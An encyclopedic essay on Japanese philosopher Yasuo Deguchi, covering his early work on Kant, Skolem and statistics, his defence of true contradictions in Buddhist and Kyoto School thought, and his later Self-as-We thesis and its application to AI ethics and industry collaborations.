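# Yasuo Deguchi: his career, his work on contradiction, and his move to AI ethics

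## Education, academic posts and early research

Yasuo Deguchi (出口康夫) is a Japanese philosopher who has taught at Kyoto University since 2002. He first worked on Kant and the philosophy of mathematics and statistics, then used modern logic to interpret Buddhist and Japanese texts, some of which he takes to assert true contradictions. In AI ethics, he is best known for a later idea, Self-as-We, the thesis that the self that acts is a "we" of people and things rather than a lone individual. He counts AI systems and robots among the possible members of that "we", and in 2023 he published a book about them, *AI親友論* (roughly, "AI as a Close Friend").

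Kitaro Nishida and Hajime Tanabe taught in Deguchi's department for decades and founded the Kyoto School, a twentieth-century philosophical movement. According to Kyoto University's (2025) guide to its Faculty of Letters, the school drew together Western philosophy, Eastern thought, religious experience, mathematics and logic. Much of Deguchi's method comes from analytic philosophy, which grew out of the work of Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell around 1900. Analytic philosophers state claims exactly and test the arguments for them, often with formal logic. Deguchi uses the name "analytic Asian philosophy" for the study of Asian thought, including the Kyoto School, with those tools.

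Kyoto University's staff database lists three degrees in philosophy for Yasuo Deguchi (出口 康夫), a first degree, a master's and a doctorate, all from Kyoto. It also lists doctoral study at the London School of Economics, where it says he completed the credits, but no degree from there. The entry gives no dates or teachers' names. The only firm date is 23 March 1996, when Kyoto granted him the doctorate for *超越論的実在論の試み* ("An Attempt at Transcendental Realism"). The National Diet Library's catalogue record does not list the examiners.

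The dissertation is about the ontology of Kant's critical period, the years of the *Critique of Pure Reason* and its successors. Kant called himself a transcendental idealist because he held that objects in space and time are appearances that depend on the form of human sensibility. He used "transcendental realism" for the mistake of taking those objects for things in themselves. Deguchi nevertheless looked for a transcendental realism in Kant's own ontology. He had already written about Kant's idealism in *カントの超越論的観念論について* ("On Kant's Transcendental Idealism", 1991), which opens with a numbered list of Kant's main theses. The second is that objectivity and necessity are concepts with the same extension, meaning that they apply to exactly the same things. Few Kant commentaries begin this way, and listing numbered theses before arguing for them is typical of analytic philosophy.

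Deguchi's first listed post was a lectureship at Nagoya Institute of Technology, from 1998 to 2002. He then moved to Kyoto University's Graduate School of Letters, where he became assistant professor in 2002, associate professor in 2007 and professor in 2015. The 2007 change was probably not a promotion, because in April of that year Japan abolished the rank of *jokyōju*, which Kyoto translates as "assistant professor", and gave its holders the new title of *junkyōju*, "associate professor".

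His status after March 2026 is less clear. Kyoto's entry, last updated on 20 January 2026, lists him as professor in Letters "to the present". *Deguchi Yasuo*, his page in the National Institute of Informatics' national grants database, lists two affiliations for 2026, professor in Letters and specially appointed professor at Kyoto's Institute for the Future of Human Society. These records don't show whether he moved from one post to the other when the Japanese academic year began in April or held both at once.

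### Kant and Skolem on mathematics

In 2011 and 2012, Deguchi published a two-part study of Kant and Johann Andreas Segner, on how Kant arrived at his notion of construction in mathematics. Kant thought that mathematicians construct concepts as well as analyse them, which means that they exhibit a concept in something a person can intuit. His example is 7 + 5 = 12. He held that we reach twelve by counting on from seven with five fingers, or with five points as in Segner's arithmetic book, because we cannot find it just by inspecting the concepts of seven, five and addition.

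Algebra is the hard case for Kant's theory of mathematics as construction. To show that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², a geometer can draw a square with sides of length a + b and cut it along two lines into four pieces. An algebraist multiplies out the brackets by rule, using letters that don't resemble any quantity. Kant's account leaves out the algebraist if construction means picturing, but it covers both if construction means operating on signs step by step according to a rule, a reading much closer to what people now call computation. Kant spoke of "symbolic construction" in algebra but said little about it. In 2002 Deguchi published a paper presenting algebra as a buried motif of Kant's theory of mathematics, and in 2006 another whose title sets construction beside visualisation and algorithm.

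Like the algebra paper from the same year, *スコーレムの有限主義* ("Skolem's Finitism", 2002) focuses on construction. Deguchi places Thoralf Skolem (1887–1963), a Norwegian mathematician and logician, among the constructivists, who hold that a mathematical object exists only once someone has constructed it. He names Kant as one of their forerunners. He uses "construction" to mean a finite series of separate steps that a rule fixes in advance.

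Deguchi illustrates the divide between constructivists and classical mathematicians with two proofs that transcendental numbers exist. These are numbers that solve no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Joseph Liouville gave examples in 1844, such as the sum 1/10 + 1/10² + 1/10⁶ + 1/10²⁴ + ..., where the exponents are the factorials. According to Deguchi, Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that such numbers must exist without producing one, by assuming that the real numbers can be paired off with the natural numbers and deriving a contradiction. Classical mathematicians accept both proofs, but constructivists accept only Liouville's. The contrast is a good one, but the history is slightly wrong. Cantor's diagonal argument, which Deguchi dates to 1874, is from 1891, and both this argument and Cantor's 1874 method produce a particular transcendental number when applied to a list of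 the algebraic numbers. The proof that constructivists reject is the later textbook version.

The dispute also concerns logic. Under the principle of excluded middle, every statement is either true or false ("A or not-A"). Intuitionists, the best-known constructivists, count a statement as true only when there is a proof of it, so they do not assert the principle for every statement. Deguchi's example is the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. In 2002 mathematicians had neither proved nor refuted it, so an intuitionist could not yet assert "A or not-A" about it. Skolem was also a constructivist, but he kept excluded middle. The puzzle of the paper is how he could do both.

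Skolem's version of finitism admits only what a finite procedure can define and check. In 1923 he built a system of arithmetic, now called primitive recursive arithmetic, that has no phrases ranging over all the natural numbers. It allows "for every number" and "there is a number" only with a stated limit. Its definitions use recursion. "Less than", for instance, has two clauses: nothing is less than 1, and a is less than n + 1 if a is less than n or equal to n. To check whether 2 is less than 3, one applies the second clause and stops on finding that 2 equals 2.

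General laws can still be stated as formulas with free letters, such as a + b = b + a. In a 1950 lecture, Skolem called such statements "finitarily interpretable and verifiable" but did not explain the phrase. Deguchi takes interpreting the law to mean replacing the letters with numbers, which gives 1 + 2 = 2 + 1, and verifying it to mean calculating both sides, which gives 3 = 3. Euclid's theorem that the primes never run out can also be kept if it is rewritten with a limit, so that it says that for any n there is a prime greater than n and no greater than n! + 1. For n = 3, one searches from 4 to 7 and finds 5. The twin-prime conjecture could not be rewritten this way, because nobody had a comparable limit on where the next pair would be.

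Every statement left in the system reduces to equations between numbers, which anyone can settle by calculating, so an intuitionist has no reason to withhold assent from "a = b or not a = b". Both sides can therefore accept the law of excluded middle within this arithmetic. In his English abstract, *Skolem's Finitism*, Deguchi writes that the finitist "trivializes" the dispute over whether a statement can be true without being provable. In the paper, he calls the finitist's move a strategic retreat to the territory where the law is safe.

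"Retreat" is the right word, and it limits the result. Even stating the twin-prime conjecture requires going beyond finitist mathematics, which reopens the old dispute. Deguchi's account of certainty is weaker still. He says finitist theorems are especially certain because they can be checked by numerical calculation, but 3 = 3 tests the law for only one pair of numbers and would not expose a faulty proof that failed for another pair. Deguchi partly concedes this when he says that mathematical induction proves the theorem and calculation only checks it. Skolem himself claimed less, telling his 1950 audience that he was no fanatic and did not mean to condemn other methods.

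### Statistics, trials and simulation

Kyoto University's list of Deguchi's papers includes seventeen from 1991 to 2007. Seven of these are about probability, statistics or clinical trials, and fewer are about Kant.

Deguchi's paper "Randomise Doctors, Not Patients!" (2001) addresses a conflict between ethics and method in randomised trials. These trials assign treatments by chance so that doctors cannot steer healthier patients towards the treatment they favour, but this also prevents a doctor from choosing the treatment for her own patient. Matthews (2026) traces the method's high standing to the British trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, published in 1948, and adds that medical researchers still understand randomisation imperfectly. Deguchi returned to the conflict in a 2003 paper on trials of ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood of patients whose lungs have failed.

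The slogan of 2001 matches a design that statisticians call cluster randomisation. Suppose twenty doctors see ten patients each. The organisers draw lots for the doctors rather than the patients, and ten doctors give all their patients treatment A while the other ten give B. No doctor then has to treat two similar patients differently because of a random draw. But patients of the same doctor tend to resemble one another, so each patient adds less information. With a modest correlation of 0.05 between patients who share a doctor, the 200 patients provide about as much information as 138 independent patients would (200 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.05).

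The title of a paper from 2000 states that the neo-Bayesian justification of induction is incomplete. Bayesians represent belief by probabilities and revise them by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in, and some have hoped that this explains why past cases are a guide to future ones. But people can follow the theorem and still disagree about what past cases show. If a drug has cured ten patients out of ten, someone who began by treating every possible cure rate as equally likely now gives the eleventh patient an 11/12 probability of being cured. Someone who began by treating every possible sequence of cures and failures as equally likely still gives 1/2, because exactly two sequences of eleven begin with ten cures, and only one of them ends with another. Bayesians can reply that people with different starting points converge as data accumulate, which is true of people who have ruled nothing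 out. But the second person's starting point rules out learning from past cases, and the theorem alone gives no reason why that is wrong.

After his work on statistics, Deguchi turned to computer models. NII lists two grants that he led, one on chaos research (2004–05) and one on computer simulation as a new phase of scientific thinking (2006–08), with "empirical testability" and "prediction" among the keywords. Chaotic models are hard to test because small errors grow quickly. In the rule that replaces x by 4x(1 − x), with x between 0 and 1, a small error roughly doubles at each step, so an error of one part in a million makes the result useless after about twenty steps. A failed long-range forecast is therefore weak evidence against the model, and researchers have to test it in other ways, such as comparing the statistical pattern of its output with the data.

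### Scientific realism

Deguchi returned to the topic of his dissertation, scientific realism, with a different kind of material. The question is whether anything in the world corresponds to a well-tested model. Scientific realists hold that the unobservable things in successful theories, such as electrons, exist and that the theories are at least roughly true of them. Between 2009 and 2011 he published a defence of the correspondence theory of truth based on "robustness", a paper on when electrons became real, and another in English on what he called "activity realism".

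Robustness is the agreement of independent methods, and measurements of the speed of light are a clear example. In the 1720s James Bradley calculated the speed from a yearly shift in the apparent positions of stars. In 1849 Hippolyte Fizeau sent light through the teeth of a spinning wheel and got a value about 5 per cent too high. Léon Foucault used a rotating mirror in 1862 and got within 1 per cent. A telescope, a toothed wheel and a mirror have few sources of error in common, so it would be a strange coincidence if errors had led all three methods to nearly the same value.

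An anti-realist can reasonably reply that the measured speed of light lasted, but the account of what light is did not. Physicists went from particles to waves in an ether to the electromagnetic field. Agreement between instruments supports the speed but leaves open what light is. A realism about activities, if its name is a fair guide, can readily accept this, since it can hold that light really does travel at that speed while allowing that physicists may again change their minds about what light is.

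### The label "philosopher of logic"

Neither Kyoto University nor Deguchi himself describes him as a philosopher of logic, though there are some grounds for the label. He later collaborated with logicians, the keywords of his grants include non-classical logic and paraconsistent logic (a logic in which a contradiction does not entail every statement), and the Skolem paper depends on a logical law. Kyoto University's 2025 guide lists him under "Philosophy of mathematical sciences; Analytic Asian philosophy" and gives "Philosophy of Logic and Information" to a colleague, Ryosuke Igarashi. On the Institute for the Future of Human Society's profile page, Kyoto University's *Yasuo Deguchi*, he lists his fields as Kant, probability and statistics, scientific realism, East Asian Buddhist thought, Dōgen (the thirteenth-century Zen master), the Kyoto School and the self, and does not include logic.

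Of Deguchi's seventeen papers up to 2007, only the two on Skolem are close to the philosophy of logic, and he wrote the longer one as a contribution to the philosophy of mathematics. "Philosopher of science and mathematics" therefore describes him better in those years. Logic became central to his work from about 2006, and by then he was using it to interpret Keiji Nishitani, a Kyoto School philosopher.

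## Contradiction in Asian thought and "What Can't Be Said"

Keiji Nishitani (1900–1990) was a student of Nishida's. His late essay "Emptiness and *Soku*" (1982) is partly about a word that East Asian Buddhists put between opposites, as in "form *soku* emptiness". *Soku* (即) means something between "is" and "cannot exist apart from". In the title of a two-part study published in 2008, Deguchi called Nishitani's late philosophy a "dialetheic monism". Monism is the view that everything is ultimately one, and dialetheism is the view that some contradictions are true. Kyoto University lists two more of Deguchi's papers on the essay, from 2009 and 2012, and one from 2010 on Nishida's logic of "place".

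Also in 2008, he published a short paper in English with the logician Graham Priest, the best-known defender of dialetheism, and Jay Garfield, who translates and interprets Indian and Tibetan philosophy. Much of Deguchi's later work on contradiction came from this collaboration.

### A logic that tolerates contradictions

In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so anyone who accepts one must also accept trivialism, the view that every statement is true. Dialetheists avoid this by using a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail every statement. Priest published a simple one in 1979 and named it LP, for "logic of paradox".

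LP has three truth values: only true, only false, and both. "Not" swaps the first two and leaves "both" unchanged. If "only true" ranks highest and "only false" lowest, "A and B" takes the lower value of its two parts and "A or B" takes the higher. An argument is valid if its conclusion is at least true (only true, or both) whenever all its premises are.

Now let A be both true and false, and let B be only false. Not-A is then both as well, and so is "A and not-A". The premise is true, though also false, while B is not true at all, so B does not follow. The classical proof that B does follow goes wrong at its last step:

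| Step | Statement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and not-A | both |
| 2 | A (from 1) | both |
| 3 | A or B (from 2) | both |
| 4 | not-A (from 1) | both |
| 5 | B (from 3 and 4) | only false |

The last step assumes that the truth of not-A rules out A. Giving it up is a drawback, because people reason this way all the time. For example, if the keys are in the coat or the car, and they aren't in the coat, then they're in the car. Priest answers that the step is still reliable wherever there are no contradictions, which is nearly everywhere. LP also keeps the principle of excluded middle, unlike intuitionistic logic.

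Priest and Richard Routley coined the word "dialetheia" for a true contradiction, with Wittgenstein's image of a Janus-headed statement in mind. LP lets someone accept a dialetheia without having to accept every other statement, but it gives no reason to think that any dialetheias exist. To argue that they do, Priest usually points to sentences such as "This sentence is false", though with Garfield and Deguchi he looked to Buddhist philosophy.

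### "The Way of the Dialetheist"

Priest met Garfield at a conference when Garfield was finishing a translation of Nāgārjuna, who founded the Madhyamaka school of Buddhism in India around 200 CE. Priest recalled in *The Logic of Paradox*, an interview with Tricycle, that he and Garfield told Tibetan monks that Nāgārjuna believed contradictions could be true. Half the monks found this obvious and the other half said it couldn't be right. Garfield and Priest argued in *Nagarjuna and the Limits of Thought* (2003) that Nāgārjuna found true contradictions at the limits of thought but was still a highly rational thinker.

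Deguchi's work with Garfield and Priest goes back to a joint talk in Cambridge in 2005. The three then wrote an eight-page paper, *The Way of the Dialetheist* (2008), which starts from the fact that Buddhist texts are full of sentences that look contradictory. They grant that many of these are harmless. A writer may state a contradiction only to refute an opponent who is committed to it, or may be using *upāya*, "skilful means", which are words chosen for their effect on the listener. The writer may also be speaking in metaphor, or using a word in two senses, so that a thing is real in one way and unreal in another.

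If none of these explanations fits, the author is asserting a contradiction literally and unambiguously. The three hold that some Buddhist contradictions are of this kind. A reader who uses a paraconsistent logic does not need to explain them away.

### The exchange of 2013

The argument depends on which sentences pass the test. Kyoto University supported a symposium on the question in 2012, and six critics and the three authors debated it a year later in a special issue edited by Koji Tanaka, one of the critics.

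Tanaka disputed the evidence from Dōgen. In *Shōji* ("Birth and Death"), Dōgen identifies birth-and-death, the cycle of rebirth, with nirvana, the release from it. In the translation used in 2008, he adds that there is nothing such as birth and death to be avoided, which seems to deny the existence of what he has just discussed. Tanaka translates the line as advice not to avoid birth and death. In *A Mountain by Any Other Name* (2013), Deguchi, Garfield and Priest reply that Dōgen's negative words, *naku* and *nashi*, deny that a thing to be avoided exists, and that a different verb ending would be needed to say that one does not avoid it.

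The point about grammar is good, but it doesn't produce a contradiction, because "There is no dog here to be afraid of" can be true with a dog in the room. Their second argument is stronger. Dōgen opens the chapter with a saying of the Chan master Kassan, that if there is Buddha in birth-and-death, there is no birth-and-death. He then tells readers to work out what it means. If the chapter is his answer, he probably did have non-existence in mind. Deguchi and colleagues conceded that two other passages Tanaka discussed, including one about mountains being mountains, don't contain a dialetheia.

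Brook Ziporyn thought the three were too cautious. Speaking for Tiantai, the Chinese school founded by Zhiyi (538–597), he held that all statements contradict themselves and that all are true, a view known as trivialism. He based this on his reading that Tiantai identifies everyday truth with ultimate truth. Identical things share all their properties, so if ultimate truth is contradictory, every everyday truth is too.

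In *Two Plus One Equals One*, Deguchi, Garfield and Priest (2013) reply that Zhiyi described a "round fusion" of three truths, which he called both one and different. Whatever round fusion is, they argue, it does not mean that every property of one truth also belongs to another. They add that Tokyo being the capital of Japan is not contradictory.

This reply shows how loose the 2008 test is, since whether a contradiction counts as unambiguous depends heavily on how hard the reader looks for a second sense. When Zhiyi calls the truths both one and different, Deguchi and colleagues take him to mean that they are alike in some respects and unlike in others. In the same passage, Zhiyi calls the truths both integrated and disintegrated. Deguchi and colleagues consider this a probable dialetheia because they cannot see how integration could have different respects, but a country can be integrated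 economically and divided politically.

### Siderits and the two truths

Mark Siderits raised the most serious objection. Madhyamaka philosophers distinguish conventional truth, such as the fact that there are tables, from ultimate truth, which is how things are apart from human concepts. They call a table "empty" because it has no intrinsic nature. It depends on its parts, its causes and the people who treat it as a table. If the table exists conventionally but not ultimately, there is no contradiction, just as a dish can be cheap in Osaka and expensive in London.

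In *Does a Table Have Buddha-Nature?*, Deguchi, Garfield and Priest (2013) reply that the distinction cannot remove every contradiction, because some arise within the account of ultimate truth itself, and they name three.

An intrinsic nature is a property that a thing has independently of everything else. The argument is that all things essentially lack one, so their emptiness seems to be just such a property, and the nature of things is to have no nature. The weak step is the move from "essentially" to "independently". The number 3 is necessarily smaller than 4, but not independently of 4. Likewise, a table could be necessarily empty, but only because of the other things it depends on. A line the three quote from the Perfection of Wisdom literature is better evidence: "all phenomena have one nature—that is, no nature".

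The second contradiction is Siderits's own slogan that the ultimate truth is that there is no ultimate truth. He does not mean it literally. He thinks Nāgārjuna was giving up the search for a final theory of everything, and that "all things are empty" is a provocation, which only has to have its intended effect. His critics compare this to shouting "Quiet!" to silence a room. They reply that someone can still ask why people should see things as empty, and they think the only good answer is that things are empty.

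That reply is too hasty, since useful instructions need not be true. A driving instructor may tell a learner to treat every parked car as if it were about to pull out, though most won't. The reply works better against Buddhists who claimed to know how things are, as many plainly did.

The third contradiction is about language. If words always distort, they cannot express ultimate truth, but a philosopher who says this has expressed something true about ultimate truth.

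The old commentators don't settle the dispute. Deguchi and his colleagues translate one verse of Nāgārjuna as "Everything is real and is not real", while Siderits uses "or" instead of "and" and takes the Buddha to be teaching different things to different audiences. Candrakīrti, a seventh-century commentator, also reads the verse as meant for different audiences. Buddhapālita, an earlier commentator, appeals instead to the two truths, conventional and ultimate. Deguchi and his colleagues conclude that the commentaries favor neither side.

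They also concede that neither Nāgārjuna nor Candrakīrti expressly endorsed contradictions. According to a post on OUPblog, Candrakīrti called anyone who accepts a contradiction "crazy". They claim that both men were committed to each half of certain contradictions, and they call this reading a "friendly amendment". This makes their case easier to defend, but shifts its focus from what Madhyamaka philosophers believed toward what their arguments imply.

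Two other critics accepted some contradictions but tried to limit them. Tom Tillemans suggested that a Buddhist might assert A and also assert not-A without ever asserting "A and not-A". The three saw no principled way to assert both without asserting their conjunction. In LP there is none, because a conjunction is true whenever both its parts are. Takashi Yagisawa placed the contradictions in impossible worlds. According to the summary by University of Hawai'i Press (2013), the three insisted that the contradictions hold in the actual world. Yagisawa later wrote a paper on logic with Deguchi.

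### The book of 2021

Tanaka joined the three as an editor of *The Moon Points Back* (2015), a collection on Buddhism and analytic philosophy. Deguchi's chapter there, "Constructing a Logic of Emptiness", brings together Nishitani, paraconsistent logic and Jizang (549–623), the leading thinker of Sanlun, the Chinese form of Madhyamaka.

Robert Sharf, a historian of Chan (Zen in Japan), then joined Deguchi, Garfield and Priest. The four held a Japanese research grant from 2017 to 2019 to study Dōgen (Garfield 2023). For a second grant, from the Templeton foundation, Deguchi, Garfield and colleagues planned three seminars and up to three volumes. They already expected to show that people reach contradictions by rational inquiry and not by a "mystical refusal of reason".

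In the book that followed, *What Can't Be Said* (Oxford, 2021), Deguchi, Garfield and colleagues argue that finding a contradiction can deepen a philosophical position instead of disproving it, and that many East Asian philosophers understood this. Their focus on East Asia moves the discussion away from India, where Siderits's case is strongest. Priest told *Tricycle* that Asian philosophers accepted contradictions more readily because they had no Aristotle to forbid them. This explains China better than India, since he and his co-authors say in their reply to Siderits that the Indian logicians Dignāga and Dharmakīrti narrowed the options.

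The chapters are in roughly historical order, and different authors drafted them. Garfield and Priest wrote about the two Daoist classics, the *Daodejing* and the *Zhuangzi*. Garfield alone wrote about the *Vimalakīrti Sutra*, in which a goddess scolds a monk for thinking that silence is wiser than speech. Deguchi's chapter is on Sanlun and Tiantai, and Sharf's is on Chan "cases", the short and often baffling exchanges between master and student better known as kōans. Chapters on Dōgen and then Nishida follow.

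The paradox of ineffability runs through the whole book, and in *Knots in the Dao*, the chapter on the Daoists, Garfield and Priest find it in the *Daodejing*. The text opens with the statement that a Dao, or Way, that one can put into words is not the constant Dao, and adds that the nameless is the beginning of heaven and earth. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. To describe a thing is to mark it off from other things.
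2. The Dao is the source of everything that anyone can mark off, so it is not one of those things.
3. Therefore no description applies to the Dao.
4. But steps 2 and 3 describe the Dao.
5. Therefore some description both does and does not apply to it.

Priest (2021) points out in *Dao De Jing and Mūlamadhyamakakārikā* that the same thing happens in other traditions. Philosophers who hold that something is ineffable also describe it when they explain why.

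Two Tibetan philosophers, Tsongkhapa (c. 1357–1419) and Gorampa (1429–1489), tried to avoid the contradiction of describing an ineffable ultimate. They said the real ultimate is ineffable, and that people who talk about "the ultimate" are talking about a nominal one, a rough substitute made of words. Constance Kassor defended Gorampa's consistency in 2013. Priest replies that "the real ultimate is ineffable" is itself a statement about the real ultimate. If it is only about the nominal ultimate, it is false, because people can describe the nominal ultimate.

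Priest's answer rules out this way of avoiding the contradiction, but there is a simpler one. Someone who has never tasted a pineapple won't learn the taste from a description, however long. The taste is ineffable in that sense, but we can still truly say that it is sweet. If the *Daodejing* means only that words cannot convey the Dao, step 3 is too strong and there is no contradiction. This reading is harder to apply to Candrakīrti, who quotes with approval a sutra that calls the ultimate "inexpressible in words".

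### Nishida's contradictory self-identity

Deguchi wrote the Nishida chapter with Naoya Fujikawa, who is not one of the book's four main authors. In *Dialetheism in the Work of Nishida Kitarō*, Deguchi and Fujikawa (2021) attribute two contradictions to Nishida. The first is that the subject must be knowable as an object and cannot be known as one. If knowing a thing means setting it before oneself as an object, the knowing self cannot know itself, yet people do know themselves. Kant addressed a similar problem by distinguishing the self that thinks from the self that appears in experience. His solution is consistent, but it leaves the thinking self unknown, so it doesn't help anyone who holds, as Nishida did, that we know the thinking self.

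The second contradiction is that the self both is and is not identical to the world, and both is and is not identical to itself. Nishida called this relation "contradictory self-identity". A potter belongs to the world, and the clay shapes her movements as much as she shapes the clay, but she also stands apart from the world as a maker. A critic would say that this is identity in one respect and difference in another, as Deguchi and his co-authors said of Zhiyi.

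One label for Deguchi's reading is "compartmentalized trivialism", though it appears neither in the chapter's abstract nor in the titles of his talks on Nishida. Taken literally, it means that every statement is true within one compartment of reality, while outside it some statements are only false. A paraconsistent logic allows this because contradictions inside the compartment do not entail unrelated statements outside it.

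It is difficult to keep the trivialism compartmentalized. If the self is in the compartment and is identical to the world, then the world seems to be in the compartment too. To prevent this, Deguchi would need a kind of identity under which identical things need not share every property, much like the round fusion that he and his co-authors found in Tiantai. He has since extended his reading of Nishida to physics, and in October 2023 he gave a talk on Nishida and quantum mechanics titled "The Inconsistency of Physical Reality".

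### Reception

Balogh (2022) published a one-page review of *What Can't Be Said* (2021) in *Religious Studies Review*. In an endorsement, Frank Perkins of the University of Hawai'i calls the book "rare in taking those paradoxes seriously" as claims about reality. The bookseller Abbey's also carries praise from Evan Thompson and from Ziporyn, who calls it a "fine study". Ziporyn's support doesn't mean that defenders of consistency have been persuaded, since in 2013 he wanted more true contradictions than the authors did.

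The dispute over interpretation continued in a *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The Fifth Corner of Four*, a related book by Priest alone. The reviewer argues that Nāgārjuna and others did not say much of what Priest attributes to them, and that his project may therefore lose some, though not all, of its significance. The same doubt applies to *What Can't Be Said* wherever it reports what a particular thinker believed. It has less force against the paradox of ineffability, which a reader can assess without knowing whether anyone in ancient China accepted it.

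## From the self as "we" to the ethics of AI

While Deguchi was working on Nishida's claim that the self both is and is not the world, he was also developing his own view of the self. According to Kyoto University's list of his talks, he lectured in 2017 on "Self as Anyone" in Dōgen. By August 2018 he was speaking on "Self as We", with a subtitle about reviving an "East Asian holistic self". In April 2018 he had also introduced a workshop on Society 5.0, the Japanese government's name for a society that merges online systems with physical life.

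### The argument for Self-as-We

Deguchi has stated the argument in several versions. The most careful is in Deguchi's *人とAIのあるべき関係* ("The Proper Relationship between Humans and AI"), a set of slides for a study group at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The slides are undated, but a companion document is dated 4 August 2026. The step from the agent to the self comes from an earlier set, Deguchi (2023), in *WEターン* ("WE-turn"). Put together, the argument runs as follows:

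1. No one can carry out any bodily action alone. Deguchi calls this fundamental incapability.
2. Every bodily action therefore needs many agents, where an "agent" is anything that has effects, whether or not it acts on purpose. Together they form a system that is necessary and sufficient for the action.
3. The subject of an action must be both necessary and sufficient for it.
4. The subject need not be aware of acting, as long as it includes at least one member who can be aware of taking part.
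5. So the subject of every bodily action is the whole system. It has many members, including me, and works as one, so the right word for it is "we".
6. The self is the subject of bodily action.
7. So the self is a "we".

His usual example is riding a bicycle. The rider needs a working bicycle, the people who invented and built it, roads, traffic lights, oxygen and gravity. If any of these is missing, she cannot ride. She also cannot fully control them, since even a well-kept bicycle can break. In 2023 Deguchi described her as entrusting part of her agency to all these things with no guarantee that they will accept it. A typhoon also has many causes, but step 4 rules it out as an action because none of them is an "I" that could know it was taking part.

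Deguchi applies the argument to thinking as well, because thinking needs a brain and a language. He changes Descartes's *cogito*, "I think", to *cogitamus*, "we think".

He considers step 1 too basic to prove and only illustrates it, which is reasonable, since a cyclist clearly needs oxygen. The argument depends most on step 3, which Deguchi introduces as a premise without arguing for it separately. A pianist cannot play without a piano, but we don't usually conclude that the piano is playing too. Step 3 is also hard to apply strictly. The rider could have used a bicycle from a different factory, so the factory that made this one was not necessary. But if everything the ride depended on counts, the "we" includes things that existed before there were people.

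A defender of the ordinary view can say the rider is the agent because she intends to ride and guides the movement. Deguchi grants that she has a special place. In the 2026 slides he says the "I" is the only member who can always be aware of taking part, and that people mistake this for being the subject. But he needs step 3 to show that it is a mistake.

In step 6, Deguchi chooses a definition of the self. He notes that other philosophers have identified the self with the subject of perception or consciousness, and he accepts that each individual has her own body, perceptions and feelings. A philosopher who identifies the self with the subject of consciousness could therefore accept the first five steps and still hold that each self is an individual.

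### Buddhist sources and logic

In *人〈わたし〉と人格をもったAI〈e-ひと〉が共生する〈WE社会〉へ* ("Toward a WE Society Where People Live with AI Persons"), Deguchi (2024) presents fundamental incapability as a modern version of an East Asian tradition of "holy fools", for whom foolishness is a virtue. His examples include the *Zhuangzi*, a bodhisattva in the Lotus Sutra who refuses to look down on anyone, and Shinran (1173–1263), who called himself foolish and founded the largest school of Japanese Pure Land Buddhism. Shinran is the closest match, since he taught that people cannot save themselves and must rely on the Buddha Amida. In 2021 Deguchi gave a talk on the discovery of incapability in a related practice, chanting Amida's name.

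In 2023 Deguchi published "Self-as-Anything", a three-part article on self, world and others in Dōgen. Dōgen himself uses an image much like the bicycle in *Zenki* ("Total Working"), where he compares life to riding in a boat. The passenger works the sail and the oar, but the boat carries him, and he makes it a boat by riding in it.

However, none of the seven steps has a Buddhist premise. Rejecting Buddhism is therefore not enough to refute the argument, and step 3 has to be justified even to readers who admire Dōgen.

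The argument doesn't need true contradictions either, so someone who thinks that no contradiction is true could accept Self-as-We. Deguchi did, however, give a talk in November 2018 on "Self and Contradiction" and how to formalise a holistic self, and he continued to work with logicians on the subject. He wrote "Logic of Alternative-I" (2022) with Takuro Onishi, Ryota Akiyoshi, Maiko Yamamori and Takashi Yagisawa, who had been one of his critics in 2013. Kyoto University's page for a project on the "we" lists several papers by Akiyoshi on proof theory, the mathematical study of proofs. The 2022 paper continues Deguchi's work in logic, but its title doesn't show whether the logic is paraconsistent.

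### The individual in the "we"

According to Hitachi's report on a symposium in March 2025, Deguchi said that people are not self-standing and that the independent "I" is "an illusion". Statements like this raise the worry that the "we" will override the individual. One reason to take this worry seriously is that several Kyoto School philosophers defended Japan's wartime state. Deguchi knows this history. In 2012 he gave a talk on one of these philosophers, Iwao Kōyama, whom he called a "wartime opinion leader" in the title.

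His first reply is that individuals still exist, but only as members. He writes 私 for the isolated "I" and わたし for the "I" that belongs to a "we". He also says that a "we" can be good or bad. A bad one excludes outsiders and forces its members to conform, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and he says every member has a duty to "soften" it.

The third reply has become stronger over time. In 2023 Deguchi wrote that the individual is merely the "final decider", who presses the last button in a decision that many others have shaped. In 2026 he called the "I" the only permanent final decider, at least where its own body is seriously affected, and treated this as a right that others must respect. For example, when a patient is considering an operation, her doctor, her family and what she has read all shape her choice. She may choose to share the final decision with her husband, but nobody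 may take it from her.

This would protect her quite well, but Deguchi uses "we" for two different things. In the argument, it means everything one action requires, such as the road and the oxygen. When he talks about good and bad "we"s, he means communities that can exclude or oppress people. A cyclist depends on the road, but it doesn't follow that she belongs to any particular community or owes it anything.

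### Who is responsible?

If "we" do everything, then "we" are responsible for everything, and it becomes hard to say whom to blame. Deguchi accepts that people share some responsibility even for a murder by a stranger, but says the heaviest share normally falls on the owner of the body that did the killing. In his view, the rest of us have a duty to change the conditions that lead to murder, such as poverty or the spread of weapons. Most people would accept that duty, but having it does not make them partly to blame for a murder that has already happened.

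The weights also can't come from the argument for the "we". A murder needs a victim as much as a murderer, and Deguchi said in 2026 that people subjected to power are indispensable members of the "we" that exercises it. But the victim deserves none of the blame. The murderer, unlike the victim, intended and controlled the act, and the ordinary view already uses intention and control to identify the agent.

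### Work with NTT and Hitachi

Deguchi's ideas about the self soon attracted technology companies. In January 2020 he gave a talk on joint research with NTT, Japan's largest telecommunications company, and Hitachi.

At the March 2025 symposium, Shinichiro Eitoku of NTT described a project related to the self called Another Me, a digital copy of a person that acts without instructions and reports back to the original. His team ran into puzzles and turned to academics at Kyoto University. For example, people may accept an avatar as you even if it looks nothing like you. They now distinguish a "functional I", a collection of abilities, from an "indexical I", the one who is acting here and now. A perfect copy of your abilities would share your functional I but not your indexical I, because it would be acting somewhere else.

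In 2020 Deguchi, Junji Watanabe of NTT and three others published a paper on a Self-as-We scale, a questionnaire for assessing the self as "we". Another paper that year looked at how the self as "we" related to depressive tendencies during the pandemic. Kyoto University's entries for the two papers do not give the sample, the items or the results. A scale like this cannot test the philosophical thesis, because if everyone's self is always a "we", high and low scorers differ only in how much they feel or recognise it.

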